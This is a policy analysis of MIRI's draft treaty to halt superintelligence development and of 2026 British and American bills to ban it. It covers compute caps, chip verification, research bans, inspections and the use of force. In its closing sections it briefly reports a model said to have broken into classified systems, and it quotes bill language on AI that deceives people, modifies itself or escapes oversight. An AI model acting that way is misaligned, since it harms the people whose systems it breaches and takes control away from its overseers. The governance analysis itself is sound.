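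### Checking how chips are used

Under Article VII, inspectors must be able to confirm that chips in declared facilities are not running forbidden training. They could visit in person and use tamper-proof cameras, or measure electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators could declare what their chips are running, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to see if the results match. Future chips might include features that monitor how they are used or let the council switch them off remotely.

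The technical body could also restrict how chips work. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slower connections between them would let a company run a chatbot but make it hard to train one. The distinction is less clear for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin studied these limits in a project supervised by Scher. Their paper, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), describes the analysis as a starting point for future work.

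Other methods are also at an early stage. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya outlines a system that rival states could add to existing data centres, and asks engineers and policy experts to point out mistakes. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that dangerous AI activities are hard to distinguish from benign ones.

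If the technical body decides that the checks are not good enough, operators must switch the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. This rule is sensible because nobody can use the lack of a reliable method as an excuse to carry on, but it could be extremely expensive. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that verification measures might take around a year to put in place. If governments had not prepared in advance, then under a strict reading many data centres would have to shut down for months, including those that only run existing models. The technical body would then face enormous pressure to approve weak checks.

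Building controls into chips would eventually reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop controls that can resist tampering by a competent state. They think governments could then add them to existing chips in another year or two, if they already know where the chips are.

Article VII allows different checks at sensitive sites, such as data centres belonging to intelligence agencies, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Without this exception, the United States and China would probably refuse to sign. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may find it unfair. The exception also creates a weak point, because a government that wanted to train a forbidden model in secret would probably do it at one of these sites.

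### The research ban

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It covers four areas:

- Training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computation it needs.
- Ways to train AI across scattered sites or get around the compute thresholds.
- Advances in the manufacture of AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

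A division of the technical body would sort this research into "controlled" and "banned". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and make it available for review. They would have to prohibit banned research, and could not fund, publish or teach it, or help anyone else do it. If a banned project were split between countries, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second who uses chips in a third, each government would be responsible for stopping its part. Research on specific uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

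The main argument for banning some research is that a limit on computation wouldn't stop people from developing better algorithms. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient algorithms are possible. They also worry that someone could build superintelligence with a completely different approach that needs few AI chips, such as one based on detailed maps of the brain. The technical body could extend the ban to such approaches if they became promising.

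More efficient chips could make monitoring harder. They use less electricity for the same work, so a secret data centre would be easier to hide. Better consumer hardware could also let people train capable models outside the declared facilities.

The first category mentions training methods but omits ways to make a finished model more capable by improving how it uses computation while it answers. The commentary on Article VIII says the ban should cover such advances in inference, and the article's list is not exhaustive, so the technical body could add them. It should do so from the start, because the draft lets people keep using the most powerful existing models.

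The draft also does not explain how the ban would affect alignment research. The halt is mainly meant to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, but safety methods can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, became one of the techniques that made chatbots useful. Article VIII has no exemption for such work. Officials could classify it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under supervision, but a nervous official might ban it.

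### Interviews, employment records and auditors

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. It would also have a secure way for people to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident.

International checks would rely more on people than on machines. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on similar ones, and could monitor where they work. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Auditors from both countries could also work inside selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from forbidden research.

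Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people can build frontier AI. They estimate that the top companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial, based on six technical reports and announcements from leading developers that list about 2,700 contributors in total. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and around a million work for the most important chip companies, so officials could not follow everyone with relevant skills.

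The checks should work fairly well against large projects, such as another company like OpenAI, because someone would notice if 300 well-known researchers left their jobs and moved to the same remote town. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would do much less to stop a few people testing a new approach on ordinary computers. But the ban is partly meant to prevent unexpected breakthroughs by such small groups.

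### Scientific freedom, hobbyists and authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues answer several objections in their paper. Their reply about hobbyists is convincing, because nobody will reach the monitored range by accident. Very few people own as many as 16 H100s, and a single H100 would need about 117 days to reach 10^22 FLOP in 8-bit. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer might need one to three years.

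MIRI compares the 16-chip limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so some laboratories would have to register their chips and perhaps move them, though they could still use the chips remotely.

The protection for hobbyists also depends on the research ban. Without the ban, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers or give up on the agreement. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and doubt it would work. Someone who wants a lasting halt and cares about hobbyists' privacy therefore has a reason to accept limits on researchers.

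Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting scientific freedom by banning research but see no other way to prevent superintelligence. Their reasoning holds if governments want the halt to last for decades. For a halt of two or three years, a low enough cap might make up for the progress researchers would make in that time, so the ban would be harder to justify.

Scher and colleagues' claim that the ban can be "relatively narrow" is less persuasive. The ban covers publishing and teaching, and might eventually reach brain-inspired AI and other fields that have little to do with today's models. The restrictions on chip manufacturing would probably affect ordinary electronics too, because factories use some of the same processes for AI chips and phone chips. They admit that the ban may have to be somewhat broad within AI but expect negligible damage elsewhere, which seems too optimistic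 given the chip rules.

The ban might also be illegal in some countries. The United States already restricts nuclear weapons information, even when private citizens produce it, but its Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. The Court might have decided the question after the government sued in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. A ban on teaching certain machine learning methods would affect far more people and would surely be challenged in court.

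Researchers might accept some restrictions voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments but let the biologists continue most of their work. Many AI researchers would have to change fields, so governments would probably need to offer them good jobs as well as threaten them with penalties.

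The reply to concerns about authoritarianism is the weakest. Scher and colleagues agree that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled the first obedient superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people, could gain unrivalled power. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and conducts extensive surveillance, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

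The comparison works for people who expect superintelligence soon and think someone could control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could. If they are right, the case for the halt rests on the danger of extinction, and fear of dictatorship adds little. The comparison also does not work for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because that person would expect the drawbacks of surveillance now and the benefits much later.

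The safeguards need to be in the agreement itself. The draft calls for officials to keep personal information as confidential as possible and lets researchers request clarification of what is banned. But it gives them no right to refuse an interview with officials of a rival government, or to appeal to anyone outside their own country if they lose a job because of what they know. A Chinese researcher might reasonably be afraid to speak to American officials with a Chinese official in the room. Negotiators could add a right to a lawyer, an independent appeals panel and a renewable time limit on the monitoring of each person without weakening the limits on training or chips.

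## MIRI's draft agreement: who decides, inspects and enforces

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China most of the power to set limits on training, chips and research, check compliance, and act when a state breaks the limits. Article III makes them the first members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The Council oversees the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff apply the limits day to day. Every other party joins the coalition without a vote on the Council.

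Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without the United States and China, because they lead the world in AI, and that a small Council can react quickly. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else through their influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. Other powerful states might negotiate seats. MIRI's later summary more candidly describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

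### Two governments with a veto each

The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for at most two four-year terms. It acts only by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Neither member government could loosen the limits alone, which protects the halt if one changes its mind.

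The same rule lets either government stop the agreement from working. The Council's members fund it, and the draft has no fallback if they can't agree, so one of them could stop inspections by refusing to approve a budget. Nobody takes over if they can't agree on a new Director-General. Dismissing one also takes both votes, so either government could keep in office someone the other no longer trusted.

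Other parties have little say. The Council can invite some of them to join its debates and show them sensitive information, and each party sends a representative to the division that classifies research. But under Article XIV the Council can amend the agreement by consensus, while other parties can only recommend changes. A country that joined would therefore be accepting in advance any amendments the United States and China later agreed on. India or Britain might well demand a seat on the Council for this reason, and each new Council member would add another veto.

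If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can act alone to immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. For example, if someone published a method that cut the computation needed for a given model to a tenth, the Director-General could lower the training cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day.

The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The new method would still exist then, and a government whose companies wanted to use it could let the lower limit expire by doing nothing. Keeping the lower limit until both governments voted to raise it would be safer. The draft also leaves open whether a Council member can veto the change during the thirty days, and whether the Director-General can reissue it when it expires.

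### Approval and testing of smaller models

The two governments would have the most direct power over individual companies in the monitored range, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run in writing, and they have no deadline and don't have to give reasons.

If a Japanese company wanted to train a model for warehouse robots with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and its main competitor was in Shenzhen, the Chinese inspector could delay approval for months. Japan could complain, but the complaint would end up before the Council, where China has a veto. Requiring written reasons for delays would take very little effort and would make such abuse easier to spot.

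Article XIII lets the technical body test models after such runs to learn how capable a model can now be made with a given amount of computation. If small models keep improving despite the research ban, the limits are too high. Staff would run the tests at the body's own facilities or in monitored data centres. Governments might receive a summary but would not get access to each other's models. The Director-General could release details, even to the public, if this might reduce the chance of human extinction.

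According to the commentary, the technical body should also watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better. But Article XIII covers only models that went through declared training under the agreement, so a powerful model from before the agreement would not be tested unless someone declared further training on it. Negotiators should add these earlier models to the article, because they would be the most capable ones in use.

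### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine monitoring covers data centres that governments have declared. Article X provides challenge inspections for sites they may have hidden.

Suppose a technician tells the technical body that she installed 2,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse in Brazil, and satellite images show unusual heat there. Japan asks for an inspection. An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". The draft doesn't define this phrase, but a witness and matching images should be enough. The Council can ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. If both Council members approve an inspection, Brazil must open the warehouse within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Brazil and Japan must both accept the inspectors, and the technical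 body keeps lists of approved people so that Brazil can't stall by rejecting everyone. The inspectors report to the Council only information relevant to the agreement.

Two thousand H100s doing useful work half the time in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. The 24 hours start only when the Council calls the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. If Japan first asked Brazil for an explanation through the dispute procedure, Brazil could take five days to reply, and the run might finish before inspectors arrived.

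A day's warning is enough time to erase every computer in the building. Moving the hardware is harder, since 2,000 chips fill about 250 servers weighing more than 30 tonnes, but that difficulty only helps if officials are already at the gate. The chips alone would prove a violation at an undeclared site, but they are legal at a declared one, where the proof would be in the records. The cameras and other monitoring already installed at declared sites therefore matter more there than a surprise visit.

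The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory, and only the Council can change that number. The limit stops governments from harassing each other. Twenty is plenty for Brazil, but not many for a country with thousands of places to hide chips. A government with one secret site could use up the limit by letting rumours spread about 20 empty warehouses, and would then face no more challenge inspections that year. Countries outside the agreement have no duty to let inspectors in.

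### If the warehouse is in Nevada or Sichuan

No rule keeps a Council member from voting on an inspection of itself, so the United States or China could lawfully block one on its own territory. Either could also block an inspection of an ally.

Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but that treaty has the opposite default. Under the Convention, an inspection requested by a party goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting country nor the accused country can vote. No government has ever requested such an inspection, probably because accusing another state so openly is very damaging politically.

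Copying the rule wouldn't work with two members anyway, because if China couldn't vote on an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States would decide alone. New START, a bilateral nuclear treaty, offers a better model. It let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year of the other's nuclear forces without a vote. MIRI's draft already has an annual limit of 20 inspections, which would be enough to prevent harassment. The United States and China could each have the right to use that quota on the other, and the Council would vote only on inspections elsewhere.

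### What the two powers can check for themselves

The draft partly makes up for the veto by letting the United States and China use their own intelligence agencies to verify compliance independently. The technical body must pass on everything it receives. Parties also promise not to interfere with or hide things from each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, in wording borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

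This gives each power a check that the other can't veto. The United States doesn't need China's vote to study satellite images or question a defector, and if that evidence pointed to a site in Sichuan that China refused to open, the refusal would be suspicious. But satellites can't show what a few hundred chips are doing in a basement, and Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside a rival's military facilities. Most other countries have far weaker intelligence services, so they would have to rely on what the two powers chose to tell them.

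Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. Under Miotti's treaty, an engineer on a secret government project had no international body to turn to. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body must offer confidential reporting channels and let whistleblowers stay anonymous. Contracts that forbid such reports are void, retaliation against whistleblowers or their families is a violation, and parties must offer asylum and safe travel. The United States similarly set aside up to 750 visas for former Soviet weapons scientists in 1992. Scher and colleagues also considered cash rewards, but thought governments might see them as payments for betraying one's country.

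Two rules in Article X conflict. The technical body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives and may not "filter or withhold" anything. Under a literal reading, it would have to pass a Chinese engineer's report about a secret Chinese project to the Chinese government, and French evidence of a hidden American data centre to the US government. The copies of partly trained models that the technical body can demand might also reach both governments, although Article XIII bars parties from access to models they did not train. Few people would dare to report a superpower under these rules, but a sentence exempting sources and models from the sharing requirement would solve the problem.

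### Settling disputes

Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of violating the agreement or misusing force first notifies that government, the Director-General and the Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for worried governments to wait for a ruling before attacking.

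If the explanation doesn't satisfy the party that complained, the Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical meetings. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, require a government to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend forceful action under Article XII.

Here too the Council needs consensus, so it could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that its recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, but both countries also have vetoes in the Security Council, as do three others. The draft also provides no court or arbitrator, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. An independent panel could at least handle smaller cases that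 neither superpower has much reason to fight over, like that of the Japanese robot company.

### From sanctions to air strikes

Article XII lets parties act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, they start by restricting trade, freezing assets, banning visas or appealing to the Security Council. If these measures fail, they may take "protective actions", which include sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing chips, disabling a facility and, as a last resort, striking AI hardware with military force.

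The rules apply to countries outside the agreement as well as parties. They also apply to any project that breaks the training limits without authorisation, because the draft presumes that such a project aims at superintelligence. A party can act without the Council's permission, but it must keep the action necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and publish a statement explaining the purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to change a regime or take territory or resources, and it must stop once the threat is gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the action as a provocation.

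The Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a party that went too far, but again only by consensus. If the United States bombed a data centre that turned out to be running weather forecasts, it could block the Council from condemning the strike, while a small country that did the same could not.

### Whether the use of force would be legal

The draft justifies these actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects that right "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but here the danger might be years away or might never come. Israel also claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

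The parties could still give each other some legal basis for enforcement, since a state can consent to foreign forces on its own territory. But they can't consent for a country that never joined, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The more promising route is a Security Council resolution declaring unauthorised work on superintelligence a threat to peace. It could bind every country, but Britain, France and Russia would each have to support it or abstain.

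Scher and colleagues reply, much as members of a defensive alliance would, that stopping a superintelligence is common defence because one built anywhere would threaten every party. They add that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable and when it must stop. They also think that clear threats deter better than vague ones, and that deterrence is essential against leaders who wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. MIRI's summary presents the whole agreement as a way to avert war by giving frightened governments alternatives, such as inspections and a dispute procedure.

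The argument for writing the rules down is the best of these, because a secret understanding between Washington and Beijing to bomb suspicious data centres would be worse than a public one with conditions. The comparison with an alliance is weaker. NATO promises to respond when someone attacks a member, whereas this coalition could attack a country that had attacked nobody and believed its project was safe. This difference won't matter much to people who share MIRI's view of the danger, but a government that doesn't share it would see a pact that lets its rivals bomb its computers.

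### Whether force would work

The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that precedents show only that governments can do such things, and don't guarantee success. Iraq is also a warning, because after the 2003 invasion American inspectors found none of the stockpiles that had supposedly justified it. An AI project would be even easier to misjudge, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running.

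The threat of force is also least credible against the two countries where it matters most, the United States and China. They have the most chips and the best researchers, but they also have nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking a war that might kill hundreds of millions of people. Protective actions would mainly threaten weaker countries. The United States and China would be deterred mostly by the fear that if one resumed the race, the other would too.

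Smaller countries might hesitate to join for another reason. They would have to gather their chips in a limited number of places, and the technical body would pass the register of those places to the two powers. Both measures would help a military plan air strikes as much as they would help inspectors. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this explicit. It notes that Iran agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, Natanz and Fordow, and that both were bombing targets in June 2025. The November draft drops the example and writes of "disabling" chips where the earlier commentary had "destroy", but the risk to a country that declares its chips is the same.

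### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would not accept it as a separate party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the NPT, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Taiwan could similarly declare that it would follow the AI agreement and accept inspections.

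The nuclear precedent is a little weaker than the draft suggests. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan follows the NPT without having signed it, but the government in Taipei signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations. Taiwan was continuing an obligation it already had, while the AI agreement would need a new one, which Beijing would have to approve.

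A declaration by Taiwan would not be enough either. Article I allows only parties to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips and the means to make them, and Article VI normally forbids selling chipmaking equipment to anyone else. Read literally, these articles would force Taiwan's chip factories to close. Negotiators would need to treat Taiwan as a party for these purposes. China would then have a veto over new equipment for Taiwan's most important industry, and might want its own inspectors inside the factories.

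Article XII creates a worse problem. It forbids permanent occupation or annexation, but Beijing could argue that taking Taiwan isn't annexation because a country can't annex its own territory. It could then use a claim that a Taiwanese factory was secretly supplying a superintelligence project as a pretext for an attack. Taiwan would be right to insist on a clause requiring the Council's prior consent for any protective action against it, which would give the United States a veto.

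### What changed after the book

The version published with the book in September 2025 had almost the same limits on training and chips, but a very different system of governance. Its Article III would have created an International Superintelligence Agency modelled on the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties would have met in a conference at least once a year, with one vote each.

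| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China at first |
| Approving a challenge inspection | A majority of the Council | All Council members |
| Training runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can extend the review | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
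| Information on declared runs | The agency keeps it confidential unless it finds a violation | The technical body shares it with the United States and China |
| Emergency changes after 30 days | Lapse unless a majority of the Council approves them | Lapse unless all Council members approve them |
| Amendments | Every party must accept them | The Council decides |
| Budget | All parties pay, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members pay |

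Much of the rest stayed the same, including the 24-hour rule, the limit of 20 inspections and the five-day reply, and the rules on the use of force are nearly identical. The November draft is somewhat less strict with researchers. It calls for monitoring their employment but not their whereabouts, and its commentary no longer cites the death penalty available under American nuclear secrecy law as a possible model for punishment.

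The two versions differ most when a superpower cheats. Under the September version, eight of fifteen votes would approve an inspection in China, so China would need seven other members on its side to block it. China could still refuse to let the inspectors in, but that would openly violate the treaty. Under the November version, China could lawfully refuse the inspection by voting against it.

In its notes to the September version, MIRI had already discussed a narrow deal between the United States and China as an alternative. It recognised that governments might not want to give an international organisation so much authority, or might doubt its independence from its strongest members. This deal would let the two countries keep the most autonomy, and they could recruit others later. MIRI took that option in the November draft. That draft is probably easier for the two powers to sign but harder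 for other countries, and it is less able to expose cheating by the two governments most capable of building superintelligence.

The September draft needed changes, which MIRI had allowed for. MIRI wrote that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, and offered the draft as a starting point that might contain "foolish mistakes".

### Six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. Appendix C of the November draft describes one hypothetical path with six stages, but does not recommend it.

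In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration banning certain uses of AI and pledging not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The declaration would build on the two countries' 2024 understanding about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Both countries would also start tracking chips and developing ways to verify a later agreement.

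In the second stage, they would set up secure communication channels between senior officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs. Once a year they would confidentially disclose what their most important AI systems can do, what hardware those systems run on and where the data centres are. Other countries could join using the same reporting forms.

The burdens begin in the third stage, when the two countries negotiate the training cap, the chip rules and the research ban, and test whether they can verify how chips are used. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, the world uses the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentration of power, and in the sixth it builds superintelligence safely.

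The stages would let governments practise on small promises before they had to trust each other with large ones, as they often did in nuclear arms control. But the stages have no dates and no test for when to move to the next, and companies could keep training larger models throughout the first two. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay lets chips spread around the world, which makes them harder to track.

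In the notes to the September version, MIRI advised against small steps that leave AI research running, because it considered the situation already out of hand and doubted that it would become much clearer in time. That objection applies more to the first stage's declaration than to tracking chips, because a government needs to know where its chips are before it can join any version of the halt. Governments could avoid most of the delay by negotiating the third stage's limits while carrying out the first two stages.

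## The 2026 bills and the campaign for a treaty

In 2026 supporters of the treaty drafts also asked legislators to ban superintelligence at home and order their governments to seek a treaty. Legislators in Britain and the United States introduced such bills that September, about two weeks apart. The campaign for the bills built on a public statement from 2025.

### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, organised the statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) later quoted this one-sentence demand in a draft bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, lists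 some less likely allies among the signers: Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

A more specific open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The 2025 demand has no time limit or compute threshold, and it does not specify who would judge whether its two conditions are met. This lack of detail probably helped it attract people who would disagree about the terms of a treaty.

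The condition about the public is new, as neither Miotti's 2023 treaty nor MIRI's agreement gives the public a say in when to lift the limits. On a strict reading of the statement, the ban would stay if most people didn't want superintelligence, even if every scientist thought it was safe. But a poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could easily give different results on what people want.

In March 2026, Sanders used both texts to argue for a different measure, a halt to building AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. He introduced the bill on 25 March, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026).

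In Britain, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January. One peer recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could come close to reaching it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The committee's work helped set a global standard. This is a good argument for acting early, but the embryo rule is easy to apply because it only requires counting days. Superintelligence has no comparably clear threshold, so the treaty drafters resorted to counting FLOP.

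In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, argued that Britain should lead because it had helped negotiate the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. His precedent is weaker for AI, because Britain had its own nuclear weapons to bargain with in 1968, whereas its leading AI company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned.

### Two bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI wrote it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement. Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September.

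The British column below is based on the text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The American column is based on the sponsors' press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, and on Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| | British bill | American bill |
|---|---|---|
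| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human ability in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Other prohibitions | AI research that AI itself directs, and deliberate work on certain dangerous skills | Work on advanced AI during a temporary pause, and some dangerous abilities |
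| Compute threshold | None | 10^25 operations, for the pause |
| Maximum penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, plus daily fines | Forced dissolution |
| International duty | Ministers must seek a worldwide ban | The United States must pursue agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere |

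### How far the British bill reaches

The British definition is based on what an AI system could do to the state, not on how it compares with people. This avoids arguments about which humans and which tasks count, but it may cover more than its supporters intend, since the definition doesn't require the AI to act on its own. In a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti quotes the head of America's National Security Agency, who said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. If a model could do the same to British intelligence agencies, a prosecutor could argue that it already meets the definition, even if it only hacks when someone tells it to. Sobel has also proposed a separate amendment on shutting AI down in emergencies. Its definition, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, is better because it covers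 only AI that can "autonomously compromise national security" and also escape oversight.

The bill's offences start well below superintelligence. It names four "precursor skills" that an AI could use without meaningful human direction: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Anyone who deliberately tries to materially improve an AI's ability in one of these skills counts as helping to develop superintelligence. If a London company trained an AI to find weaknesses in its clients' systems by breaking into them with permission, its engineers could face life in prison, because the AI would need the skill to break in without permission too.

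The bill would treat accidents more leniently. Developers would have to take precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes, such as filtering training data, and a developer who ignored them would normally count as reckless if the breach was connected to the danger. Unlike MIRI's presumption of intent, this presumption could be rebutted with evidence. But a company could not defend deliberate work by showing that it followed its own safety framework or hoped to benefit people.

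Of the four bans in *A Narrow Path*, the bill most clearly keeps the one on AI improving AI, though in a narrower form. The ban applies when an AI shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. The research would stay legal if an engineer approved every such stage, even without understanding what the AI proposed. Human researchers could keep looking for better algorithms, although the Home Secretary could later restrict other kinds of research with Parliament's approval.

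The bill contains no compute cap or training licence. The Home Secretary would have to monitor computing capacity, and the main providers would record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose. The strongest power is an emergency direction, which could stop a company's work for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule. It could be issued when a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a dangerous level. This is close to the pause in the conditional treaty, except that a minister decides instead of a safety institute.

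Inspectors could test a company's models and forbid it to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder for developers to train models to pass. Only the Home Secretary can order these visits, which the bill calls "challenge inspections", whereas MIRI's draft lets another government request one. The bans bind the Crown, so Britain's own intelligence agencies could not legally build superintelligence.

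The treaty duty is unusually detailed. Ministers would have to seek an agreement with verification, inspections and ways to persuade other countries to join. They would also have to hold a ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report to Parliament annually on the negotiations. The first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims. A minister who didn't believe in the treaty could meet these requirements without pursuing it seriously, but would find it harder to drop the subject quietly.

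The bill is unlikely to get that far. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support it but is exploring narrower measures on national security risks. *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) notes that legislators often propose bills like this without government backing to draw attention to an issue. The campaign has done that fairly well. Miotti reports that more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties called on Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the bill. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would at least bring the subject to the governments that matter.

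### The American pause

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their first summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chatbots already match people at a broad range of tasks, so a court might have decided that companies were already selling superintelligence. The bill as introduced requires AI to exceed human ability across most domains. This is still vague, but it probably excludes today's products.

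Sanders and Casar's definition has two tests joined by "or", so a prosecutor would need to prove only one. The test that compares AI with people resembles the one in Miotti's 2023 treaty. The other test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, closely resembles MIRI's definition.

It is less clear what happens to AI that falls short of both. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as being able to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify their own functions. Stan instead describes the ability to modify their own functions as a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans any system that can deceive people, it would threaten most existing chatbots, but it would have a much smaller effect if it only requires officials to watch for deception.

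The pause would begin at once for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Because the length of the pause would depend on hiring, a president who opposed the policy could prolong it by leaving the department's posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who would write weak rules.

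The 10^25 figure is ten times MIRI's cap. A company could train just below 10^25 during the pause, and at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 9 × 10^24 a year from now would match a 2.7 × 10^25 run today. The pause would then have to rely mainly on the restrictions on dangerous abilities.

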